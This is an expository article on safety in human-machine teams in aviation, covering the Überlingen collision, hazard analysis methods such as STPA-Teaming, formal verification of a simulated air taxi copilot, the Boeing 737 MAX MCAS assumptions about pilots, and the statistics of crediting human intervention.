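In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course above Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend. Seconds later, the airliner's collision-avoidance system gave an instruction to climb, while the matching system in the other aircraft, a cargo jet, gave an instruction to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

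Aviation rules now explicitly require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system when it contradicts a controller. The system takes priority because it measures the other aircraft's position directly, responds within seconds, and coordinates its instructions with the other aircraft's system. If one crew follows its instruction and the other improvises, this coordination can make a collision more likely. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre and may depart from the instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft.

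Automated systems differ in how far they let a person override them. Airbus's computer-controlled airliners normally prevent a pilot from exceeding limits such as a maximum bank angle, while comparable Boeing aircraft resist but let the pilot exceed the limit by applying more force. UN Regulation 157 lets a driver override an automated lane-keeping system by steering or braking, but it allows the car to weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision. Letting a machine override a person is dangerous when the machine's data is wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would.

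Under one simple rule, either party can stop the vehicle, but both must agree before it moves. This suits a car stopped at a school bus, provided that the car does not agree solely because the assistant says it can go. The rule would have made the disruption during the San Francisco blackout worse, because every car that needed agreement would have stayed where it was. It also does not suit an air taxi in flight, which has no equivalent of standing still.

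The air taxi could let either the pilot or the monitor start a climb at any time. An automatic climb would continue unless the pilot held down a switch to cancel it, as in the F-16. A pilot who saw a crane overhead could then stop the climb, but it would continue if the pilot was confused or busy on the radio and did nothing.

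## Finding the team's failures before deployment

Suppose an engineer tests an air taxi's automatic climb and the pilot's cancel switch separately, and both pass. On a real approach, a pilot who is busy on the radio feels the nose rise, mistakes the climb for a malfunction and holds down the switch until it is too late to clear a roof. The climb and the switch both worked, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

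Traditional hazard analysis largely examines a system one part at a time. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, engineers list the components and work out how each could fail and what would happen if it did. This covers a laser scanner failure, but it has no obvious way to include a pilot misunderstanding a copilot that is working correctly.

Hazards can arise even when every part of a system works. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analysed a prototype robot with two arms that hold patients with weak upper bodies in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold the patient because of the radiation. Many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state. For example, at the end of the session the arms go soft to make the patient more comfortable, and helpers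 take over a few seconds later. If the helpers are late, the patient may lose support even though the robot worked as designed.

### Linking two decision cycles

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to look for such failures while a design is still on paper. They treat the person and the machine as each going through a cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what they observe), deciding and acting. The two cycles may run at very different speeds. The analysis has five steps:

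1. Draw both cycles side by side, with an arrow wherever one party's action gives the other something to observe.
2. List the arrows that cross between person and machine.
3. Ask general questions about how each exchange could fail.
4. Rewrite each possible failure in terms of the actual system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Some of the questions in step 3 concern the person's intent. The person may use the machine's output as the designer meant, use it wrongly (misuse), ignore it (disuse) or deliberately use it for another purpose (abuse). Six other questions concern the machine's output. Larwood and colleagues apply the method to an imaginary airport where software recommends a landing order for aircraft. The examples in the table are illustrative.

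| Property | Question | Possible failure at the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | One recommended order in ten is unworkable |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | Small aircraft always go to the back |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Running the software twice gives two orders |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the output a lot? | A slight change in one arrival time reorders the queue |
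| Uncertainty | Does the system take account of doubtful inputs and report its own doubt? | A rough fuel estimate counts as much as a precise one |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the design domain? | The advice becomes useless when a runway closes |

The imaginary example was inspired by an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a busy air traffic controller missed a chance to land it sooner. In it, an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing. The software and the controller each work out where to fit it in, and the controller then chooses between the two plans. Larwood and colleagues' list of failures includes a recommended order that keeps changing and a recommendation that the controller cannot understand. They trace the second failure.

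Analysts who work backwards from the software's changing recommendations find two possible causes. The software may be near the edge of its design domain, or small changes in its input may keep altering the order it recommends. Working forwards, they find that the controller may learn to ignore the software (disuse) or may follow its advice without understanding it (misuse). An analyst who looked only at the controller's behaviour might recommend training for either problem, but a steadier recommendation would help with both.

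In an invented example, the new aircraft would add 12.0 minutes of total delay if it landed third and 12.1 if it landed fourth, and each radar update shifts each estimate by up to 0.3 minutes. The software may then change its recommended order at every update. If updates arrive every 5 seconds and the controller needs 15 seconds to check an order, the controller may never finish checking one before it changes.

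A common remedy is hysteresis, where the software changes its answer only when the alternative is better by a set margin. With a margin of 1 minute, these fluctuations could never change the order, because they can make the alternative at most 0.7 minutes better. However, the software may keep an order that is almost a minute worse than the best one. Larwood and colleagues point out that a step with hysteresis can damp the instability of the step before it, and that two unstable steps in a row can amplify each other's errors.

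The method has no fixed procedure for the tracing, so the results depend on the analyst. It also starts from the exchanges shown in the diagram, so it can easily miss one that should exist but doesn't. For example, the 2021 air taxi copilot had no way to tell whether a silent pilot had seen its warning. The diagram has no arrow for that missing signal, so nothing would prompt an analyst to ask about it.

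### Asking which commands could be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm instead. It treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards that the system must avoid.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what, what feedback they receive, and what each controller believes about the process it controls.
3. For each command, identify the conditions that would make it unsafe.
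4. Work out how those unsafe commands could come about.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to the air taxi copilot's command to climb.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | The copilot does not climb when a building is ahead |
| The controller gives a command that is dangerous | The copilot climbs towards a crane |
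| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The climb starts 6 seconds from the building, when the aircraft needs 8 |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The aircraft levels off below the roof, or climbs until it has too little charge left to land |

The first kind makes missing actions as easy to notice as wrong ones. *Unsafe Communication* applies the same list to conversations during flight tests. A crew member may leave something unsaid, say something incorrect, speak at the wrong time, or speak for too long or not long enough.

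In step 4 of STPA, analysts ask why a competent controller would give an unsafe command. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023), an operator must approve plans for a fleet of drones. The unsafe action is approving a plan so late that it no longer suits the mission. One possible reason is that the software revises its plan too often, so the operator is always reviewing the latest version. This is essentially the problem of the changing landing order, which Larwood and colleagues reach by asking about the machine's output instead of why the person's decision was late.

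### When the danger lies in the combination

STPA usually considers one controller's command at a time, which doesn't suit teams well. A pilot can safely do nothing about a bad sensor if the copilot changes it, but the situation is seriously dangerous if the copilot is waiting for the pilot to act. STPA-Teaming, an extension developed at MIT, therefore looks for unsafe combinations of commands.

If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the analyst asks when each one would be unsafe. A second table covers timing, such as one controller starting a command before the other has ended theirs. Three controllers with four commands each already have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, so the MIT method uses an algorithm that groups similar cases and automates part of the search.

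The analyst explains how an unsafe combination could arise by going through nine features of shared control, which Kopeikin and colleagues call collaborative dynamics. The air taxi examples below are illustrative.

| Dynamic | Example in the air taxi |
|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Pilot and copilot tell each other what they are about to do |
| Mutually closing control loops | The pilot steers while the copilot controls the speed |
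| Cognitive alignment | Both have the same understanding of which sensor is in use |
| Shared authority | Either can start a climb |
| Transfer of authority | The pilot takes the controls from the copilot |
| Dynamic authority | The copilot may change the sensor after five seconds of silence |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The copilot, normally subordinate, overrides the pilot near a wall |
| Dynamic membership | A supervisor on the ground joins the team in an emergency |
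| Dynamic connectivity | The supervisor loses the data link behind a tower |

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) describes a search that covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. In the air taxi, there is a gap if neither the pilot nor the copilot can act on a bad sensor, and an overlap if both can. A transfer can create a gap if one party gives up authority too early, or an overlap if it does so too late. A mismatch can leave the pilot responsible for a choice that the copilot made.

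*Both act.* Suppose the designers add the manual sensor selector that the 2021 aircraft lacked, as a button that steps from GPS to lidar to the inertial unit. GPS goes bad, and the pilot presses the button just as the copilot's five seconds run out and it also steps forward once. Each step was meant to select lidar, but together they select the inertial unit, whose position estimate drifts with time. A separate "use lidar" command would avoid this, because giving it twice has the same effect as giving it once.

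Neither the pilot nor the copilot acts. The copilot issues a warning and waits, as the 2021 rules require, but the pilot is talking to air traffic control and doesn't notice it.

*Each leaves the problem to the other.* The 2025 copilot changes sensors by itself only when the error is large. When the error is medium-sized, it warns the pilot and leaves the response to them. A pilot who has seen it change sensors by itself may expect it to do so again after such a warning, and so do nothing.

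In the last two cases, a flight log would show the same warning, no reply and no change of sensor, but the two cases need different remedies. A more noticeable warning might help the pilot who missed it. The pilot who saw it needs to know that the copilot will not act, perhaps from a display that reads "waiting for your decision". This is why STPA-Teaming separates the search for unsafe combinations from the search for their causes.

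Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that an earlier hazard analysis had covered, and found causes that the earlier analysis had missed. This is encouraging, but he was testing his own method, and a second analysis of any system is likely to find something new. Bishop (2024), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, applied the method to laser links between aircraft while the design was still an early concept. She found flaws in coordination as well as failures of individual components.

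Such methods may become more necessary. Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature and found that systems not yet in service tended to have more of the nine dynamics than systems already in use. They caution that the sample does not represent all aerospace systems.

### Proving properties of the air taxi's crew

Hazard analysis can produce a rule such as "the aircraft must not keep using an unreliable sensor when a reliable one is available", but it can't show that a design always follows the rule. To check this, Collins Aerospace and the Florida Institute of Technology used formal verification, which checks a mathematical model of a system against precisely stated properties.

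Bhattacharyya and colleagues modeled the pilot, the copilot and the sensors as connected components, using a standard language for system architecture. Each component has a contract that specifies what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. A software tool then checks whether a property of the whole team follows from the contracts. The check doesn't depend on how each component works inside, so engineers can verify a large system in pieces.

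Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks, acknowledging that nobody can impose a contract on a pilot. They treat these requirements as expectations that simulator trials can check and displays can sometimes enforce. For instance, a display could grey out the button for breaking off a landing whenever the aircraft is not landing. The most important expectation is that the pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" to every warning about an unreliable sensor at the next step of the model.

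The team proved nine properties. One of them says that an unreliable sensor can be in use only if it has just become unreliable, the pilot has disagreed with the warning, or no reliable sensor was available at the previous step. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. At step 0, GPS becomes unreliable while the aircraft is using it. The copilot warns the pilot and recommends lidar.
2. At step 1, the pilot answers, because the pilot's contract guarantees it.
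3. If the pilot agrees, the copilot changes to lidar at once, because the copilot's contract guarantees that.
4. If the pilot disagrees, GPS stays in use, which the property allows.

The proof fails without the guarantee in the second line. If the pilot says nothing at step 1, GPS stays in use even though GPS has been bad for a whole step, lidar was available, and nobody disagreed. A "step" is only one update of the model, so the proof can't show whether seven seconds are enough for a real pilot to answer.

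Bhattacharyya and colleagues left the analysis of late and missing answers to future work. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the project later examined such faults, including a delayed response from the pilot. In this kind of analysis, called fault injection, the engineer lets a component break its contract and checks which properties still hold. The project also proved each of the copilot's requirements again after adding the function that learns when the pilot wants a warning.

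### From the contract to the software

A proof based on contracts helps only if the actual copilot satisfies its contract. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote the copilot as a set of rules and built a program that translates those rules into a form a model checker can read. A model checker searches a model's possible behaviours for one that violates a property and, if it finds one, shows the sequence of events that led to it. The researchers ran 24 checks on the scenario with the unreliable sensor and 26 on the one with the blocked landing pad. The longest took 140 steps.

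Together, modelling, checking and simulation uncovered nine errors, five of them in the copilot's design. One rule covered throttle settings above and below 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle could exceed its maximum of 1.0. The copilot also missed the pilot's choice after an aborted landing. Another error was in the expectations about the pilot, who chose a landing site one step too late in the model.

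A more serious error was that the copilot recommended a new sensor without first checking whether it was reliable, although the contract required this check. The team found the gap while matching the contract's requirements to the software's rules. This was difficult because the two halves of the project had developed in parallel, and the software had no equivalent of the contract's "recommended sensor". Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore checked properties that captured the contract's intent without matching it exactly. The link between the two sets of proofs still depends partly on human judgement.

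Verification can also give false reassurance. At one point, a wrongly declared variable made every property pass, including those that should have failed. Properties that passed suspiciously quickly helped reveal such errors. A sensible precaution is to include a few properties known to be false and confirm that the checker rejects them.

Assumptions about the surroundings can hide problems too. The team gave the model checker a template of how the aircraft and its sensors behave. Without it, the checker produced impossible flights, such as one that stayed on the ground at full throttle, but also a case in which the sensors went wrong and recovered before the copilot could diagnose the error. That case deserved a closer look because it could easily happen to an aircraft passing between two towers.

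The table sets out what the 2021 work established.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| If the pilot agrees with a warning about the active sensor and the copilot has recommended another, the aircraft changes to it | Proved from the contracts |
| If the pilot disagrees, the active sensor stays the same | Proved from the contracts |
| The software changes sensors only after a fault and the pilot's agreement | Proved for the translated software, in a form close to the contract |
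| The pilot answers every warning at the next step | Assumed |
| The pilot's answer is right | Neither assumed nor proved |
| A sensor that the copilot rates as reliable gives the true position | Neither assumed nor proved |

The proofs show that the aircraft would carry out the pilot's decision, but they provide no evidence about how often a pilot would decide correctly.

### What each method would find

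The methods overlap, but each is better suited to some flaws than to others. The ratings below are judgements about the air taxi, not experimental results.

| Flaw | Linked decision cycles | STPA and STPA-Teaming | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommended sensor changes faster than the pilot can read | Likely, by asking about stability | Likely, as a reason for a late decision | Only if someone writes a property about it |
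| Pilot and copilot press the selector together | Possible, but easy to miss when looking at one exchange at a time | Likely, as an unsafe combination | Likely, if the model includes the selector |
| A rule leaves out one throttle setting | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Lidar and inertial unit share an error | Possible, by asking about accuracy or bias | Likely, if the analyst asks why the copilot might be wrong | No, if the model defines "reliable" as agreeing with another sensor |

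The first two approaches need only a rough design, so they can reveal a bad division of work while it is still easy to change. Both depend on people who know the system and ask good questions. Formal verification needs much more detail, but it can cover sequences of events that nobody would think to test. It makes sense to use hazard analysis first to decide which properties matter, and then to check those properties formally.

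Formal models are also useful when the design changes. Neogi and colleagues report that specialists from different fields used the Collins model to record their requirements and assumptions in one place. They could try a new division of work between pilot and copilot and see where it conflicted with what they had already agreed on.

### Scenarios that nobody put in the model

A research group at Iowa State University, led by Cody Fleming, objected to relying on such proofs. If the model leaves out a dangerous scenario, a successful proof does not cover that scenario and cannot by itself show that the system is safe.

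In the air taxi example, three of the nine properties state that no sensor can be the only reliable one. These properties follow from counting a sensor as reliable when it agrees with another. Agreement is mutual, so reliable sensors come in groups of at least two. But when a lidar error spreads to the inertial unit, GPS is the only sensor that is right. The proof guarantees that the copilot will never recognise this situation, so all nine properties could hold while the aircraft flew half a block off course.

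Fleming's group developed a method called STPA+ to find such omissions before the formal verification begins. It looks for three causes, which are easy to recognise in the air taxi:

- *An incorrect safety constraint.* The designers require the active sensor to agree with another one, when what matters is that the aircraft knows its true position.
- *An inadequate model of the process.* The copilot's picture of its sensors does not allow for an error that two of them share.
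- *A badly designed controller.* The 2021 copilot has no rule for a pilot who doesn't answer.

STPA+ makes analysts more likely to think of a missing scenario, but they still have to think of it. The same limit applies to every method described here. Neogi and colleagues argue that no design process will ever identify all the hazards of a complex system in an open environment.

Physical tests can reveal some of what a model leaves out. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that grasps space debris. The robot's engineers wrote 20 requirements and combined formal proofs with monitors that checked it as it ran. Some requirements seemed to hold in simulation, but tests on physical hardware exposed gaps. Simulations of pilots are at least as incomplete as those of grippers.

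### Whether the analyses prevent accidents

None of the works discussed here reports that these analyses reduced accidents. Larwood and colleagues' airport is imaginary, the mammography robot is a prototype, and the air taxi copilot flew only in a simulator. Monkhouse, who developed a hazard analysis for cars that share control with their drivers, presents the case studies as a proof of concept and says the method needs further evaluation before practitioners can rely on it in product development. The studies mostly show that an analyst can use a method to find plausible problems, but they don't show how many serious problems the analyst missed or how many of those found would have hurt anyone.

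Direct evidence that such analyses prevent accidents would be very hard to collect. Suppose air taxis designed without one of these analyses had one serious accident per million flights, and the analysis cut that rate in half. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need roughly 47 million flights in each group. Researchers could get an answer sooner by planting flaws in a design, having independent teams search for them with each method, and counting how many they find. This would allow a fair comparison of the methods, although finding flaws is not the same as preventing accidents.

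Neogi and colleagues recommend introducing new kinds of human-machine teams in stages, starting with flights for work such as fighting wildfires or bringing relief after a hurricane, where the benefit to the people at risk could justify some unknown danger. They also want operators to plan data collection that can reveal trouble before a loss or even a near miss. For the air taxi, this means recording how long each pilot takes to answer, even on flights that end well. A pilot who pressed the selector after 4.8 seconds landed safely, but came within 0.2 seconds of pressing it at the same moment as the copilot.

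## How much credit human intervention deserves

Credit for human intervention is the reduction in risk that a safety analysis claims because it expects a person to correct a failure. Suppose an uncorrected position error would make an air taxi fly into a building. If pilots nearly always climb away in time, the designers can tolerate such errors more often. Records of how long pilots take to respond to a warning are not enough to determine how much safer their presence makes the aircraft.

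### Where the credit enters

Makers of airliners begin with a functional hazard assessment. Analysts list the ways in which each function of the aircraft could fail and judge how severe each failure would be. As Neogi and colleagues explain, the standard method requires them to describe how the crew would respond and how the failure would affect the crew. The severity then determines how rare the failure must be. These are the usual figures for airliners:

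| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate allowed, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or a much heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew close to its limits, or a few serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Analysts give credit for human intervention when they rate a failure's severity. A failure that would destroy the aircraft if nobody responded may count as major if the analysts expect the crew to handle it easily. The designers may then let it happen 10,000 times as often as if it were rated catastrophic. To keep the risk of a crash at one in a billion, crews would have to save the aircraft in all but 1 of every 10,000 such failures. Analysts normally choose the rating by judgement, so nobody has to calculate or defend that figure.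 The lower rating also allows a single fault to cause the failure, which is prohibited for catastrophic failures.

Regulators also give credit for human intervention when they approve operations. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which brought together US regulators, industry and researchers, reported in 2013 that the aviation system is designed to rely on pilots. Regulators may approve an operation with less precise equipment on the assumption that pilots will make up for it. For example, pilots may use a map to confirm the aircraft's position to within 1,000 feet at the start of the take-off roll, in place of an automatic update.

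*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) describes the same reliance on human intervention in how engineers assure automated functions. When such a function raises a safety concern, current practice is to transfer authority to a human. Credit for that intervention is therefore hardest to justify for the most autonomous aircraft, where the person taking over has had the least to do.

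### Why the failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the copilot fails on 1 approach in 1,000, and a pilot would miss a failure on 10% of approaches. Multiplying these rates gives 1 approach in 10,000 on which both fail. That figure is correct only if the approaches that are hard for the copilot are no harder than others for the pilot. In thick fog, the laser scanner loses range and the pilot loses sight of the streets, so both are more likely to fail on the same approach.

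In this invented example, 10% of approaches are hard, and half of the copilot's failures occur on them. The pilot would miss 2% of failures on easy approaches and 82% on hard ones, which averages 10% over all approaches.

| In 10,000 approaches | Easy (9,000) | Hard (1,000) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Pilot would miss the failure | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| Both fail | 0.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

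The automation and the pilot both fail on 4.2 approaches in 10,000, over four times as many as multiplying their average failure rates would give. The pilot's miss rate averages 10% across all approaches, but the pilot misses 42% of actual failures because so many of them happen on hard approaches.

The general rule is

P(both fail) = average of m × average of h + cov(m, h)

where m is the machine's failure rate for a given kind of case and h is the person's. The covariance, cov(m, h), measures how far the two rates rise and fall together. For each kind of case, one multiplies the machine's distance from its average by the person's distance from theirs, and then averages the results:

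0.9 × (0.00056 − 0.001) × (0.02 − 0.10) + 0.1 × (0.005 − 0.001) × (0.82 − 0.10) ≈ 0.00032

Adding this to the 0.0001 from multiplication gives 0.00042, or 4.2 in 10,000. (The rule still assumes that, among approaches of the same kind, the copilot's failure tells us nothing about whether the pilot will miss it. If it does, the groups are too broad.)

Now suppose the engineers fix every failure on the easy approaches. The copilot then fails half as often, but the joint failures fall only from 4.2 to 4.1 in 10,000, and the pilot misses 82% of the remaining copilot failures. So a miss rate measured on an early version of a machine can be badly wrong for a later one, even if the pilots are just as good.

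The covariance can also be negative, and designers should hope it is, because a person helps most when the machine struggles with cases that people find easy. If 99% of the copilot's failures came on easy approaches, perhaps because it mistakes painted roofs for landing pads, the person and the copilot would both fail on only about 0.3 approaches in 10,000.

In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby gives a reason to expect the worse case. He observes that current automation leaves the pilot with the problem, without warning, when things get difficult. The cases that such a system hands over are therefore hard almost by definition.

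Developing two systems separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification, and the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People and software differ more than two programs do, but fog or a misleading sensor can still cause both to fail.

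Rushby describes one kind of backup that lets engineers multiply probabilities. They can examine a simple monitor, of the kind used in runtime assurance, thoroughly enough to estimate the probability that it has no faults. The chance of a joint failure is then at most the monitored system's failure rate times the chance that the monitor has a fault. The difficulty of a case doesn't affect this bound because a monitor without faults works in every case it covers, which nobody can claim of a pilot.

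### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. A high reading from a single angle sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the tail movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

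NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, examines how Boeing rated the danger of MCAS acting when it should not. Within the normal range of flight, Boeing rated it "major". That rating rested on several assumptions about pilots:

- they would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls;
- this would take no exceptional skill or strength;
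- they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column;
- they would follow the procedure they had learned by heart for a runaway tail, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves it.

Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. The simulator moved the tail as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls get heavier and noticed the nose drop. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this. In the real failure, that sensor also set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots assessed it again in the simulator, and the hazard rating did not change.

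The failure occurred on three flights:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first accident | Countered several movements, switched off the motor, switched it on again, then off for good, and trimmed by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements over six minutes, the last few only partly | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Countered two movements and switched off the motor, but was left holding a badly trimmed aircraft; power apparently came back on shortly before the crash | 157 people died |

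None of the three responses matched Boeing's assumptions, not even the successful one. After landing, the captain of the first flight told an engineer about the disagreeing instruments and a warning light. Another crew then flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault.

The second accident is especially hard to blame on training. In November 2018, the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to switch off the motor and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and appears to have used them, but that did not restore the aircraft's trim.

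The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It also found that FAA guidance allowed assumptions about pilots' responses without giving clear direction on multiple alerts, so the weakness was not limited to Boeing. The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, which it left to the investigations in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Indonesia's final report also found that the assumptions about the crew had followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

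An earlier warning came in 2012, when one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The response time assumed in the guidance was about four seconds. One slow response proves little about the average pilot, but even one is hard to reconcile with a claim that allows only 1 failure in 10,000.

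### What changed after the accidents

In seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing and other manufacturers reconsider their assumptions, taking every possible alert into account, and to tell foreign regulators about this. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for validating such assumptions, then require their use, and to set standards for displays that show crews which action to take first.

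The redesigned 737 MAX depended less on pilots to correct a failure. When the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared readings from two sensors, activated only once each time the angle of attack became too high, and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling on the column. Pilots also had to train for an MCAS failure in a simulator.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to require safety assessments that consider realistic pilot response times. It also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. In 2022, Congress exempted the two versions of the 737 MAX still awaiting approval, but required an additional check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

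An FAA rule that took effect in September 2024 standardised safety assessments across an airliner's systems, including its flight controls. The rule still requires more severe failures to be rarer, so the expected crew response matters as much as before.

Industry standards have moved more slowly. Aviation authorities asked two committees of SAE, the engineering body, to address human responses in safety assessment. Neogi and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that manufacturers had their own methods, but no established industry document described how to validate the expected responses or what evidence that required. The SAE report they cited on the subject was still a draft.

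### Estimating human error without a history

The nuclear industry has long estimated how likely operators are to make mistakes. In human reliability analysis, analysts break a job into steps, assign each step a basic error probability, and adjust it for conditions such as stress, time pressure and the quality of the displays.

SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts from a 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis. Barely adequate time multiplies this by 10 and high stress by 2. For an air taxi pilot with 20 seconds to work out which sensor is wrong, that gives

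0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.20

or one wrong diagnosis in five. If the analyst decides that the time is adequate after all, the answer drops to 2%. If the instruments are also misleading, the method adds a factor of 50 and a correction that keeps the result below 1, and the answer rises to about 91%. The arithmetic is simple, but three defensible descriptions of the same cockpit can give 2%, 20% and 91%.

The older methods account for dependence between errors. THERP, from 1983, estimates how likely a second person is to miss what a first person has missed. If the two are highly dependent, a checker with an error rate of N when working alone has a rate of (1 + N)/2. A checker who would miss 1% of errors alone therefore misses about half of the errors the first person missed. This correction is useful for two operators in a control room, but it doesn't measure how much a pilot depends on a learning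 copilot.

Estimates of human error are most credible for jobs that many people have done under observation. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint FAA and industry study that found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular aircraft design. The NTSB thought it likely that better methods existed by 2019, though certification did not require them. A new division of work between pilot and machine has no operating history, so analysts have to borrow figures from another job and guess how similar the two jobs are. Neogi and colleagues expect new kinds of human-machine team to need more such estimates than traditional cockpits, and want them to come from dedicated research.

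### What trials can prove

A trial can replace some of the guesswork. The same arithmetic that called for 59 pilots to show a 95% success rate calls for about 300 trials without a miss to claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1% (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Each tenfold improvement in the claim takes about ten times as many trials:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed with one miss |
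|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| Miss rate below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| Miss rate below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

An air taxi maker that rates an otherwise catastrophic failure as major is implicitly making the claim in the last row. If surprise is part of what makes the failure hard to handle, each trial also needs a new pilot, so testing that claim would take 30,000 pilots who don't know the failure is coming.

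Good pilots can easily fail such a test. If they miss 1 failure in 200 on average, there is a 22% chance that 300 pilots in a row will succeed. Designers who want a fair chance of proving a miss rate below 1% need much better pilots than that, or a much larger trial.

The situations that trials sample matter as much as the number of trials. The pilots in the fog example would miss 2% of failures in a trial that used only easy approaches, 10% in one that sampled all approaches, and 42% in one that sampled the copilot's actual failures. Only the last figure belongs in the safety analysis, and it is the hardest to obtain because the testers must know in advance where the copilot will fail.

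Testing alone cannot show that either a person or a machine backup has a very small failure rate. Rushby estimates that all the aircraft of one type may fly about a billion hours in total, whereas a manufacturer can test for perhaps 100,000. Even after 100,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 100,000 without one is only about 50%, unless engineers have other grounds for confidence in the design.

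### Simulated failures and real ones

In a simulator, pilots know that something is likely to go wrong, and often roughly what. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a study of how much this matters. Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams put airline pilots through abnormal events in a simulator, presenting some as in routine training and others unexpectedly. The pilots responded well and consistently to the familiar versions, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when the same kinds of event came as a surprise.

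Boeing's tests also left out the other effects of the fault. When pilots have a shaking column and two different airspeed readings as well as a moving trim wheel, they must first decide which problem to deal with, instead of having only one to identify. A better trial starts with the fault, reproduces all its effects in the cockpit, and uses ordinary line pilots who have come to practise something else.

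Simulators can also underestimate how well people handle failures. Volunteers may have little experience of the aircraft and nothing to lose, while a working pilot knows the route and wants to get home safely. The bias can therefore go either way, and no standard correction turns a simulator result into a rate for real flights. Simulator results may be close to real performance for alarming failures that pilots have practised, but they probably overestimate how well a pilot would handle a failure met once in a career, after years of normal flights.

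### Rescues that no analysis planned

Besides serving as a backup for expected failures, people deal with failures that nobody foresaw. Analysts can't give them credit for rescuing an aircraft from a hazard that is missing from the safety analysis.

Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents that found malfunctions in 55% of the events and no procedure in over 45% of "those cases". The review is the 2013 report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group. It covered just 20 major incidents, so 55% means 11. "Over 45%" could mean as few as 5 incidents if "those cases" are the 11 with malfunctions, or about 10 if they are all 20.

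The group chose incidents that official bodies had investigated and that fell short of the definition of an accident. It describes those involving malfunctions as cases in which pilots successfully reduced the risk. This selection largely guarantees that the pilots look good, because a similar failure that ended in a crash would count as an accident and be excluded.

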